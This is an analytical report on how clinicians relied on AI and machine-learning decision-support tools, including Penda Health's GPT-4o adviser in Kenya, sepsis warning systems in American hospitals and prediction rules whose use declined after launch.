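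The reviewers saw a risk to the patient in 547 of the original notes, most often an unsuitable medicine or a serious diagnosis that the clinician had not considered. They also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%) of the model's answers. These cases fall into the four cells of appropriate reliance.

| | Clinician followed it, at least in part | Clinician did not follow it |
|---|---|---|
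| Helpful advice about a risk in the notes | 118 visits | 362 visits |
| Potentially harmful advice | 67 visits | 48 visits |

Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 22% of the beneficial advice, apparently by dividing the 118 visits by all 547 risky notes, and on 58% of the harmful advice. The two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians preferred bad advice. When the researchers rechecked the most serious cases of harmful advice, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians "followed" such advice by leaving their plan alone, but had to change the plan to follow good advice. Clinicians who ignored the tool altogether could therefore have produced a similar pattern.

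The reviewers also had only the notes, and a clinician may act on advice without recording it. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful recommendations.

Penda's quality team had checked 100 answers soon after launch and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 100 would contain no harmful ones only about once in 3,000 tries, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards. The later reviewers found major concerns in 2.5% of answers. If Penda's team would have objected only to those, a random sample of 100 would contain none about once in twelve tries.

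### The second version: automatic checks

In January 2025 Penda introduced a second version that runs automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o and shows the result as a colour. Green is a tick that means no concerns. Yellow is a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up about a serious problem, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, even if they leave their decision unchanged. Because the software now checks every visit, how often clinicians act on the alerts is a more useful measure than uptake.

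Penda tested this version extensively before go-live and fixed several faults. For example, when the tool found no problem, clinicians had waited to see whether an alert was coming, so the developers added the green tick. But some problems appeared only in routine care. With many clinicians working at once, responses became too slow to be useful, and Penda's engineers had to rework the software to cut the average to below three seconds. The tool also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, so the alerts came too late.

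Korom and colleagues studied the launch from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. The group with the tool had 57 clinicians and the other had 49. The study covers 39,849 visits according to its summary, but its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

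From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made, in relative terms, 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The published results imply that the physicians rating the visits found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, so clinicians with the tool avoided such an error in roughly one visit in 14. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed on whether it contained an error, and a different panel would probably have produced different rates.

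OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians on the panel, and took part in the analysis and writing. Seven of the 18 authors worked at the company. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), it also advised on the tool's further development. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how far OpenAI's interests could affect the main comparison, but they offer less protection for explanations of why the tool worked.

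### How managers got clinicians to act on red alerts

In the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left almost as many unresolved as clinicians who could not. Penda's quality team looked at the alerts, considered most of them sound and decided clinicians needed help using them. It measured progress by the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of at least one section was still red.

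From March, managers and respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached clinicians individually. Training sessions covered real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care. Each clinician received their left-in-red rate and a ranking against colleagues, and many were surprised to rank so low. Managers praised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well, and coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit so that alerts arrived while the plan could still change.

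| Share of visits | Start of study | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Left in red, clinicians with the tool | 35–40% | 20% |
| Left in red, clinicians without it | 35–40% | about 40% |
| First check red, clinicians with the tool | 45% | 35% |
| First check red, clinicians without it | 45–50% | 45–50% |

The left-in-red rate, the share of visits that ended with a serious (red) warning unresolved, fell by about half among clinicians with the tool and hardly changed among the others. But if 35% of visits had a red warning at the first check and 20% still had one at the end, clinicians left a serious warning unresolved in roughly half of the visits that began with one.

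Korom and colleagues credit the coaching for much of the improvement. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, to 13% afterwards. The timing fits this explanation, but during the first month Penda also made the software faster and adjusted the alerts, and clinicians gained practice. No group of clinicians had the improved tool without the coaching, so the study cannot separate these causes. Coaching was also less effective with the tenth of clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved. They improved at first but slipped back towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had lost interest in the tool.

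A ranking based on red alerts could also encourage clinicians to change their plans to clear the alerts, whether or not the alerts are right. The physicians' ratings suggest that this was not the main effect. They found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment check, 54% of those ending in yellow and 34% of those ending in green. Clinicians who turned a red check green had therefore usually improved the plan.

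The fall in red first checks suggests that clinicians learned to avoid problems before the tool pointed them out. Korom and colleagues found the same trend for treatment alone. But the physicians and the software both judged the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study, so some of what they learned may have been what to write down. Penda could have switched the tool off for a few weeks and measured clinicians' errors to find out how much skill they had gained. It did not, and Korom told Park that Penda "probably wouldn’t want our clinicians to be completely without this".

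Clinicians mostly liked the second version. Of the 57 who had the tool, 36 answered a survey, and all 36 said it improved their care, though some complained of too many alerts or of advice that kept changing. Clinicians rated 12.5% of the tool's responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were positive. The median visit took 16.4 minutes for clinicians with the tool and 13.0 minutes for those without it.

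### The two deaths

During the study, Penda's staff filed 12 reports of harm or possible harm to patients, seven from the group with the tool and five from the group without it. One patient died in each group. The patient in the group without the tool was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The software, running in the background without showing its alerts to clinicians, had produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

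The other patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. The tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The infant died early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on screen and the software did not yet record whether anyone had acknowledged them. Korom and colleagues therefore do not know whether the clinician saw them.

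Korom and colleagues judge that correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths. They found no case in which its advice caused harm, but the reports cover only events that staff noticed and thought worth reporting. The infant's death also shows that, in the first weeks after go-live, managers may believe the tool is protecting patients when some of its warnings are not reaching anyone.

### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

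Four days after that study ended, researchers began a separate trial in all 16 clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the second version of AI Consult (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025, and research assistants phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial itself.

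The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return with the same symptoms, unplanned care at a higher level, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish any effect on treatment failure.

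NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. Both figures can be correct because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. For example, the Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool's group and 9% of those in the other group.

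An invented example shows how this can reverse a comparison. Clinic A treats sicker patients, and treatment fails for 3% of them without the tool and 2.5% with it. At clinic B the rates are 1% and 0.8%. If clinicians with the tool see 80% of their patients at clinic A and the other clinicians see 40% of theirs there, the overall failure rate is 2.2% with the tool and 1.8% without it, although the tool helped at both clinics. Agweyu and colleagues' estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but each estimate was very uncertain.

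The expert panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits. The notes of clinicians with the tool were more likely to contain an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate.

These 1,000 alerts also provide the trial's only data on reliance. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians rejected the advice entirely in only 232 cases, so they had followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the unjustified ones. The panel evidently often considered partial agreement insufficient.

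### Why better decisions did not show in patients' outcomes

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues optimistically chose a sample large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The failure rate without the tool was 2%, as they had planned for, although they write that failures were rarer than they had expected. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients, by the standard formula and with the trial's own allowance for differences between clinicians. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000, but he was probably referring to rarer events such as death or admission to hospital, for which the published article gives a similar figure.

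Even a large improvement in decisions may prevent few treatment failures, because most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. In the earlier study the tool prevented about 7 treatment errors per 100 visits. If 1 in 35 of these errors would have led to a treatment failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent 0.2 failures per 100 visits and lower the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.8%. A trial would need more than 200,000 patients to detect that difference reliably.

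Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, so she listened to his heart and heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, she would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home. The cold would probably have cleared up, and his treatment might have been recorded as successful in a telephone call two weeks later. Undetected high blood pressure or anaemia may likewise do no obvious harm for months or years.

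Patients' reports can even be more favourable after poorer care. In the earlier study, Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received unsuitable medicines went elsewhere for further care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only suitable ones. Some patients may judge a visit by whether they leave with the medicine they wanted. That study, too, found no clear difference in recovery. After eight days, 3.8% of patients in the tool's group and 4.3% in the other group said they did not feel better. The study had answers from fewer than 40% of patients.

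Another possibility is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. If clinicians mainly learned to describe their decisions better, the physicians' ratings would rise without patients noticing any change. When Agweyu and colleagues looked at specific actions instead of overall ratings, they found little difference. Clinicians with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly, diagnose high blood pressure or refer malnourished children to a nutritionist. Several of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients, so they do not rule out an improvement. Spending on antibiotics did fall, by about 15 US cents per patient, which is more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

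The two groups may also have been too similar for an effect to show. All of Penda's clinicians had been able to use the first version in 2024, and some of the clinicians who went without the tool in the trial had probably used the second version a few weeks earlier. If they had learned from the tool, as Korom and colleagues believe, they would have brought better habits into the comparison group. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same clinics and could exchange advice.

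Clinicians with the tool often acted on only part of its advice. The researchers wanted to test the tool under ordinary conditions, so the trial introduced no incentives to use it. The earlier study had relied on coaching and rankings. Agweyu and colleagues do not report how clinicians' responses to red alerts changed over the three months, so it is unknown whether the habits managers built in March and April lasted.

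## Sepsis and deterioration warnings in American hospitals: how experience shapes what clinicians believe

Sepsis warnings are harder to check than Penda's red alerts, which a panel of family physicians could judge from the notes of a single visit. A hospital clinician who receives a sepsis warning often has to act without knowing whether it is right, and may never find out. The early signs of sepsis, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many other illnesses. No single test settles the diagnosis, and a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) usually takes a day or more. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports that sepsis accounts for 1.7 million hospital stays a year in the United States and that only 49% of patients receive appropriate care.

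Estimates of how common sepsis is differ widely. By Duke University Hospital's definition, more than 20% of adults admitted through its emergency department develop it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins used another definition and found it in 2.1% of visits to five hospitals. Their figure is lower partly because they also included emergency patients who went home.

If a flagged patient recovers after treatment, the alert may have been right and the antibiotics effective, or the patient may never have had sepsis. A doctor who dismisses an alert may go off shift before the patient gets worse. Researchers have studied what clinicians came to believe about four American systems from such uncertain evidence.

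| System | Where | How the warning reaches clinicians | Time since go-live |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Five Johns Hopkins hospitals | An icon in the patient list opens a page where a doctor can confirm or dismiss sepsis | Logs up to 24 months; interviews from 6 months |
| Sepsis Watch | Duke University Hospital | A nurse watches a screen and phones the emergency physician | Interviews from 4 months |
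| Early Warning System 2.0 | University of Pennsylvania | An alert about severe sepsis to nurses and doctors | Survey at 5 months |
| CONCERN | Two Mass General Brigham hospitals | A green, yellow or red circle shows the risk that the patient will deteriorate for any reason | Interviews after 1–6 months of use |

### TREWS: who answered the alerts

*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) analysed logs from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning system that estimates the risk of sepsis from test results, vital signs, notes and medical history. Without interrupting anyone, it displays an icon that a prescriber (a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant) can click to see which measurements contributed most to the estimate and to record whether the patient has sepsis.

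Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS screened 469,419 visits and flagged 31,591, or about 13 patients a day in each hospital. It flagged 82% of the patients who had sepsis. Prescribers recorded an evaluation for 89% of flagged patients, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. For comparison, Henry and colleagues report that clinicians typically respond to between 6% and 45% of decision-support alerts.

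The 89% figure is generous because a single evaluation by any prescriber at any time during the stay counted. It also combines hospitals that had used TREWS for 11 to 24 months and leaves out the pilot phase at each, so it cannot show whether the response rose or fell over time.

The published totals are detailed enough to fill in, by subtraction, the four cells of appropriate reliance.

| | Prescriber confirmed sepsis | Prescriber dismissed the alert |
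|---|---|---|
| Patient met the definition of sepsis | 5,388 | 2,215 |
| Patient did not meet it | 5,256 | 15,384 |

By this count, prescribers responded appropriately to 74% of the alerts they evaluated. They dismissed 29% of the alerts about patients with sepsis, and about half of the patients they confirmed as having sepsis did not meet the definition. The true figures may be worse, because the researchers identified sepsis afterwards partly from orders that indicate a suspected infection. Prescribers who confirm an alert will usually place these orders, but those who dismiss it may not. But some dismissals may have been right at the time because the patient developed sepsis later.

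Henry and colleagues then examined 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within 24 hours after it. Prescribers who had evaluated another alert in the past 30 days were 22% more likely to respond within three hours (95% confidence interval 19% to 26%), after adjustment for the patient, the shift and the workload. Emergency department staff were also 22% more likely to respond. Prescribers were 6% less likely to respond promptly on units that had received unusually many alerts in the previous day, which may be a mild form of alert fatigue.

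The effect of recent experience could arise even if no prescriber learned to trust the alerts more. Suppose half of the prescribers always answer 90% of alerts and the other half always answer 60%. Prescribers who answered their last alert would answer the next one 78% of the time, compared with 66% for those who did not. Recent experience would appear to raise the response rate by 18%, close to the 22% in the study. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that some clinicians may be more willing to adopt new tools. Researchers would have to follow each prescriber from the first alert onwards to separate the two explanations.

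The patient's condition had little effect on whether prescribers responded to the alert, but it did affect how they responded. When patients with sepsis went on to receive a long course of antibiotics, prescribers were 46% more likely to have dismissed the alert if the patient was severely ill, and 28% more likely if the usual signs of sepsis were largely absent. They were about 20% more likely to dismiss it in the evening or at night. Severely ill patients often have other conditions that could explain the same measurements, so prescribers may have dismissed the alert because they had another diagnosis in mind.

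### What TREWS users believed about it

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at a community hospital who had used TREWS for at least six months. All 20 preferred it to the fixed-rule pop-up alert it had replaced. One physician recalled that the old alert kept prompting her and her colleagues to repeat a blood test, even after a doctor had ruled out sepsis.

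Interviewees described TREWS as a "second pair of eyes" that drew their attention to a patient or a change in the patient's condition. Emergency staff used it to decide whom to see next. Physicians said an alert might make them consider another diagnosis, but that they followed their own judgement when they disagreed with it. Several worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves, and one had seen this happen with automated tools.

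Several interviewees thought that TREWS checked each measurement against a fixed limit, as the old alert did, but it combines many measurements into one score. A doctor with this misconception could wrongly dismiss an alert about a patient whose measurements are each only slightly abnormal. However, interviewees did not feel they needed to understand the calculation. They had learned what to expect by watching how TREWS behaved with different kinds of patients. They also relied on recommendations from colleagues and department heads, and on evidence that it worked in patients like theirs.

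The researchers asked clinicians what would persuade them to act on an alert before the patient had visible symptoms. Some wanted a clinical trial. Others said they would have to dismiss an alert and later see the patient diagnosed with sepsis. Judging by the logs, few prescribers had this experience often. On average, each of the 1,965 prescribers evaluated about 14 flagged patients, about four of whom had sepsis, and dismissed the alert for about one of those four. Emergency physicians must have seen many more cases than this, and some ward doctors fewer. A prescriber who wrongly dismissed an alert would learn of the mistake only by following up the patient.

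The interviewees may have viewed TREWS more favourably than their colleagues did, because they had agreed to take part and the interviewers came from the research team. The hospital had also let clinicians influence the design. After their feedback, the developers made TREWS alert only when there was a sign of organ damage, which sepsis can cause, so that a doctor at the bedside would have something to check.

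### Prompt responses and survival

In the logs, prescribers who confirmed an alert within three hours ordered antibiotics a median of 1.85 hours sooner than those who dismissed it or did not answer in time. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025), a larger study by Adams and colleagues (2022) covered more than 590,000 visits and found that hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when the alert went unaddressed.

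The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) calls this study a trial, but nobody assigned clinicians at random to respond or not. Patients whose doctors responded promptly may have had better chances from the start. In the TREWS logs, for example, prescribers dismissed more alerts about severely ill patients, who were also more likely to die. Doctors who respond promptly may also be more attentive and give better care in other ways. Researchers can adjust for recorded severity of illness, but not for everything a doctor noticed at the bedside.

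A comparison between patients whose doctors could see the alerts and patients whose doctors could not would avoid this problem, but such evidence is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of sepsis alerts in emergency care, and only three measured what happened to patients after the alerts went into use. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% with usual care. Alerts can therefore speed up treatment, but how much TREWS affects deaths, if at all, remains uncertain. Johns Hopkins and two of the researchers, Katharine Henry and Suchi Saria, are entitled to income from the company that licenses the technology.

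### Sepsis Watch: the nurses who carried the alerts

TREWS shows its warnings directly to the prescriber, whereas Duke chose to have a nurse deliver those from its system, Sepsis Watch. Every hour, Sepsis Watch estimates each emergency patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. Rapid response nurses, who work elsewhere in the hospital, monitor the patients as coloured cards on a tablet. When a patient meets the criteria for sepsis or is at high risk, a nurse reads the chart and phones the senior emergency physician. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse checks that staff order and complete the recommended tests and treatments.

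Starting four months after the system went live, Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency physicians. The official procedure specified when nurses should call, but they had to work out for themselves how to get a busy physician to listen. They discussed several patients in one call and avoided calling around shift changes. Some began by asking whether it was a good time, while others began with details from the chart to show that they had already looked into the case. When a physician was resuscitating another patient, a nurse might have to wait an hour or two for an answer.

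The nurses also had to explain the system to physicians. In the first weeks, some physicians asked who was calling and whether the call was about a lawsuit, because they feared being liable if they decided not to treat. Others asked why a patient was at high risk, which the nurses could not tell them because the software provides scores without explanations. Some nurses felt uneasy about calling with so little information and waited for more results, so physicians got less advance warning.

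Physicians said they paid more attention to calls than to pop-ups, which they often ignored. The calls still interrupted their work, and the physicians then had to pass the information on to the resident and the bedside nurse.

The nurses came to trust Sepsis Watch more than the physicians did, and considered it much more accurate than the warning score they had used before. Physicians complained of false alarms, for example about patients with a flare-up of chronic lung disease, and one said that at least two of his patients had gone to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch. Several physicians thought it would be more useful to trainees or to hospitals with less experience of sepsis.

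The nurses and physicians had seen different evidence. Nurses could follow all the patients on the screen, including those who later proved to have sepsis, and the project team gave them data on the programme's results. One nurse had seen flagged patients arrive in her own cardiac intensive care unit. Physicians encountered Sepsis Watch only when a nurse called, and several asked for feedback on patients whose sepsis they had missed and the software had detected. The nurses had also received thorough in-person training, while the physicians had learned about the programme at meetings and by email. Three of the eight nurses had helped develop the programme, compared with one of the seven physicians, which may have made the nurses' accounts more favourable.

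Clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania were similarly divided. For *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (2019), Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues surveyed nurses and prescribers about the hospital's sepsis alert. A conference abstract from the project, *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, dates the six-week survey to five months after go-live. The system had seemed excellent in validation, where an alert multiplied the odds of severe sepsis by 13, although most alerts can still be false at that level when the condition is rare. Six hours after an alert, 42% of nurses and 16% of prescribers considered it helpful, while 30% of nurses and 9% of prescribers said it had changed the patient's care.

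Nurses may value such alerts more than doctors do because an alert gives them a reason to call a doctor, while the doctor may already have considered sepsis. Ginestra and colleagues also found that the two groups viewed sepsis itself differently. Their paper describes opinions of the system as poor overall, but a single survey cannot show whether those opinions had fallen since deployment or had been poor from the start.

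### Alerts that are correct but come too late

One Duke physician said that whenever he ordered blood cultures, he would get a call from Sepsis Watch about an hour later. In these cases he suspected an infection but was not worried enough to start the full treatment for sepsis. He and other physicians believed that the model gave blood cultures too much weight. If such a patient has sepsis, an evaluation will count the alert as correct, even though the call told the physician nothing new.

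In a hypothetical hospital, 30 of every 100 alerts concern patients who have sepsis, but doctors have already begun treating 20 of those patients. The hospital reports a positive predictive value of 30%, while its doctors find only 10 of the 100 alerts useful and may stop reading the alerts, including those 10. The developers could then improve the model's measured accuracy by catching more cases that doctors have already recognised, without increasing the doctors' trust.

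An alert can also come too early. Duke nurses reported that physicians saw stable vital signs and no reason to treat, even though the system was meant to prompt action before the patient became unstable. Henry and colleagues warn that doctors may reject predictions they cannot yet verify and so lose trust in the system. The TREWS developers accepted a later alert for this reason. The best time for an alert is after the first checkable signs appear but before the doctor notices them, which physicians at Duke thought was hard to achieve. Duke later stopped requiring calls when the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

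The most widely discussed example of poor timing is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the electronic patient records company Epic supplies to hospitals. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports an accuracy of 87%, which fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before a blood culture order. The same article says the model missed two-thirds of cases, so these figures appear to measure how well the score ranks patients by risk. If so, 50% is no better than chance, and the score was almost useless before doctors ordered a culture.

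In an independent test by Wong and colleagues (2021), the model identified 33% of sepsis cases and produced many false alerts. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* gives its positive predictive value as 12%, while Henry and colleagues cite 2.4% from the same test. The lower figure apparently counts an alert as correct only if sepsis began within 24 hours. A doctor would therefore have to check about 8 flagged patients to find one who had sepsis at any time during the stay, or about 40 alerts to find one where sepsis began within 24 hours.

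By 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* contrasts this with the success of TREWS and mainly credits the clinicians who helped design TREWS, though it concedes that the systems and hospitals differ in several ways. Accuracy may be the simpler explanation, because prescribers who opened a TREWS alert agreed with it more than a third of the time and so had good reason to open the next one.

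### CONCERN: trusting a system because it agrees

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses) is software that looks for changes in how nurses document when a patient worries them, such as recording vital signs more often or adding comments. It shows the risk as a coloured circle. Schwartz, George and colleagues interviewed eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant who had used it for one to six months for *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2022).

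Most clinicians judged the score's accuracy by comparing its colour with their own impression of the patient, and trusted it more when the two matched. One nurse said she would trust it less if a patient she was worried about showed green. Disagreement mattered less to those who treated the score as one piece of information among many. Another nurse had wondered why a patient who had kept her busy all day was not red, but she still looked at the score at the start of each shift.

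This way of judging a system is quick, but it fails in the cases where the system could help most. If the circle is red and the nurse sees no problem, she will count this against CONCERN, even if the patient deteriorates eight hours later. If she and the software both miss the danger, she will trust it more because they agreed.

With CONCERN, agreement between a nurse and the score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the score partly reflects the nurse's own worry. A worried nurse checks the patient more often, the software registers the extra checks, and the circle turns red. The nurse may take this as confirmation. One nurse said she could use a red score as evidence that a patient needed intervention. The doctor might then treat her concern and the score as independent evidence.

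Some nurses had changed how they documented, or said they would, to make the score match their own view. Schwartz and colleagues point out that this could affect the model's performance, because the developers built it on documentation that nurses wrote without trying to influence a score. The change could also add to nurses' paperwork, which the developers had wanted to avoid.

CONCERN's users wanted to know what had changed a patient's score, while TREWS users were content without understanding the calculation. The TREWS users had more experience and could check an alert against visible signs of organ damage. CONCERN went live during the Covid-19 pandemic with little in-person training, and a patient's colour-coded score could change because of how often a nurse wrote notes. One physician traced a misleading yellow circle to extra documentation unrelated to deterioration. She kept using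 the system, now aware of one way it could err.

Clinicians who have never used a system may give different reasons for trusting it than those who have. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and intensive-care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta about imagined situations. In the survey, 79% said that understanding the AI's output increased trust, a view that experienced TREWS users did not share. While 75% would trust AI for a stable patient, only 44% would for a critically ill one. This is consistent with the TREWS logs, which show that prescribers dismissed more alerts about severely ill patients.

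### How mental models form

Clinicians learned what to expect of these systems from their own comparisons, from colleagues and from what later happened to patients, and each kind of evidence can mislead them.

| Source of evidence | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with one's own judgement | CONCERN users trusted a colour that matched their impression | The system seems wrong when it is right and the clinician is not |
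| Colleagues' accounts | TREWS users followed the recommendations of colleagues and department heads | A dramatic rescue is a better story than a routine false alarm |
| Patients' outcomes | A Duke nurse saw flagged patients arrive in intensive care | Clinicians see few outcomes, and successful treatment can make a correct alert look false |

Clinicians' stories about alerts can spread quickly among colleagues. A physician who used CONCERN told Schwartz and colleagues that stories of patients whom an alert helped save would matter a lot to her. Such stories give newcomers an idea of how the software behaves before they have seen many alerts themselves, but that idea may be out of date if the hospital has since changed the software.

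Outcomes are the best evidence, but clinicians rarely see enough of them. A hospital can collect outcomes and report them to clinicians. The Duke physicians asked for such reports on cases that the software had caught and they had missed. Seeing only those cases would lead them to trust the software too much. They would also need to see the patients the software missed, the alerts they were right to dismiss, and the correct alerts that came after they had already acted.

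## Tools whose use fell after launch: prediction rules, trial alerts and an emergency-department assistant

After launch, clinicians made less use of a pair of prediction rules, an alert about a clinical trial and an AI assistant for emergency doctors, whereas use of the language-model adviser at Penda Health grew. Researchers tracked use of the rules and the alert month by month, and use of the assistant over four weeks. The researchers who studied the sepsis warnings did not track monthly use.

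### Prediction rules for sore throat and pneumonia in New York

A clinical prediction rule converts a few facts about a patient into a risk estimate. The Centor rule, for adults with a sore throat, gives one point each for fever, pus on the tonsils, tender glands in the neck and the absence of a cough. Patients with higher scores are more likely to have a streptococcal infection, which antibiotics can treat.

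Researchers in New York built two such rules, one for streptococcal sore throat and one for pneumonia, into the patient record of primary care practices. When a visit met the conditions, an alert prompted the clinician to open a risk calculator. Completing the calculator brought up a set of ready-made orders. The researchers tested the design with users and revised it before launch. Adoption reached about 60%, well above the average uptake of 34.2% that Kouri and colleagues calculated.

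The trial ran from November 2010 to November 2011. Clinicians chosen at random received the tool and training, and the others received only articles about prediction rules. Over the whole year, the tool reduced antibiotic prescribing, as intended. According to the systematic review *Reduction of antibiotic prescriptions for acute respiratory tract infections in primary care*, clinicians with the tool prescribed antibiotics in 29.2% of 586 cases, compared with 38.4% of 398 cases for the others.

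The researchers later looked at how use had changed during the trial. The 70 residents (doctors in training) with the tool had 440 eligible visits, which the researchers sorted by time since each resident's first eligible visit, not since the tool's launch.

| Time since the resident's first eligible visit | Opened the tool | Odds of opening it in the first 90 days, relative to this period | Same comparison for completing the calculator |
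|---|---|---|---|
| Under 90 days | 82% | – | – |
| 90–239 days | 56% | 3.6 times as high | 3.7 times as high |
| 240 days or more | 46% | 5.5 times as high | 4.5 times as high |

Use of the order sets also fell after the first 90 days. A three-month pilot would have found that residents opened the tool in four visits out of five. The whole-trial figure of about 60% doesn't show the decline either.

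It is unclear whether use levelled off after eight months or kept falling, because the last period included only 28 visits, by 10 residents. Treating the first period's rate of 82% as exact gives a confidence interval of about 24% to 69% for the last period.

After the first 90 days, first-year residents were more than five times as likely as more senior residents to open the tool and complete the calculator. This figure is probably an odds ratio, so if senior residents did both in 25% of visits, for example, first-year residents would have done so in about 63%.

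The researchers suggest that residents may have grown tired of the tool, learned the rules or gained enough clinical experience to do without them. Tiredness with this particular tool seems the least likely explanation, because the average resident had only about six eligible visits in the year. Learning the rules fits better, because a rule with four or five yes-or-no items is easy to memorise and the least experienced doctors kept using the tool the most.

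The reason use fell matters because a resident who adds up the points in her head gives the same care as one who opens the calculator. If residents had gone back to prescribing from habit, the tool's benefit would have been lost. The researchers did not examine whether antibiotic prescribing changed as use fell, so they could not tell which had happened.

Season and the mix of residents may also have affected the measured decline. The trial began in November, so many residents' first 90 days probably fell in winter, when streptococcal infections and pneumonia are more common. Doctors may see less reason to open the calculator in July. The last period included no third-year residents. If they used the tool least, as the comparison by training year suggests, their absence would have raised the last figure and made the decline look smaller than it was.

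### Similar tools at 33 other clinics

The research group then adapted the tools for primary care clinics in Wisconsin and Utah. *Design and implementation of electronic health record integrated clinical prediction rules (iCPR)* (Feldstein, Hess and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial in 33 clinics, 18 of which received the tools. To prepare, the researchers interviewed staff about their routines, had ten clinicians think aloud while working through written cases, and had eight more use the tools with actors playing patients. For *Live Usability Testing of Two Complex Clinical Decision Support Tools*, researchers also observed three clinicians using tools of this kind in six real visits.

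Few clinicians at the new sites adopted the tools, and *Barriers and Enablers for Sustaining Nurse-Led Use of Clinical Decision Support Tools* attributes the tools' limited effect to this. The design described by Feldstein and colleagues suggests possible causes. In New York, the alert appeared late in the visit, once the clinician entered a diagnosis or an order. In the new clinics, it usually appeared at the start, as soon as someone recorded a reason for the visit such as "cough". Many coughs come from asthma or sinusitis, for which the calculator is no help, so the developers chose an alert that did not interrupt clinicians and was therefore easy to pass over.

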